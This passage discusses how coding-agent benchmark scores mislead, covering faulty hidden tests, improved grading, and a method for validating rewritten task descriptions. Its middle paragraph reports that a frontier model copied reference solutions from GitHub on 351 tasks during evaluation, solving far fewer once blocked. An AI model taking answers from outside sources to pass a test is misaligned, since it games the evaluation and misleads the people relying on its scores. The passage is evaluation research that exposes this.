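The formula used earlier for faulty tasks shows how misleading the original scores could be. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, and an agent solves 97% of the sound tasks and 10% of the faulty ones. Its score is

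$$0.75\times 0.97+0.25\times 0.10\approx 75\%$$

The agent repairs sound tasks as well as before, but someone who knew only its 95% score on an older benchmark might attribute the 20-point drop to overfitting.

Some of the improvement in V2 may come from easier tasks, because a clearer description gives the agent more information, which mattered a great deal in the study by Kim and colleagues. The engineers tried to limit this by stating what a program must do but not how the original developer did it. Better grading also raised scores with no change to the task. The old grading program failed in 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed, and the new program had no such failures.

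The old benchmark could also inflate scores. While preparing V2, the researchers found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. V2 blocks network access to such sources, but memorised fixes could still contribute to a score of 99.4%.

Faulty hidden tests can't explain every difference between benchmarks. Agents never see these tests, so the tests can't have directly caused the 13% drop in plan compliance on SWE-bench Pro. They also can't easily explain the results on the 51 hardest tasks in V2, since at least one system has solved each of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30 of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 46, although the two tied on the other 591. That gap probably reflects a real difference between the systems, but it could come from general ability as easily as from overfitting.

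Dan and colleagues' method of checking their revised task descriptions would also help diagnose a low score. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a fix from the revised description alone. The researchers kept the revision only if this fix passed the hidden tests. If a competent programmer given the same text as the agent also fails, the task is probably at fault. If the programmer passes, the agent lacks something the task requires, and changing the wording, language or scaffold can help show whether its habits are too narrow.
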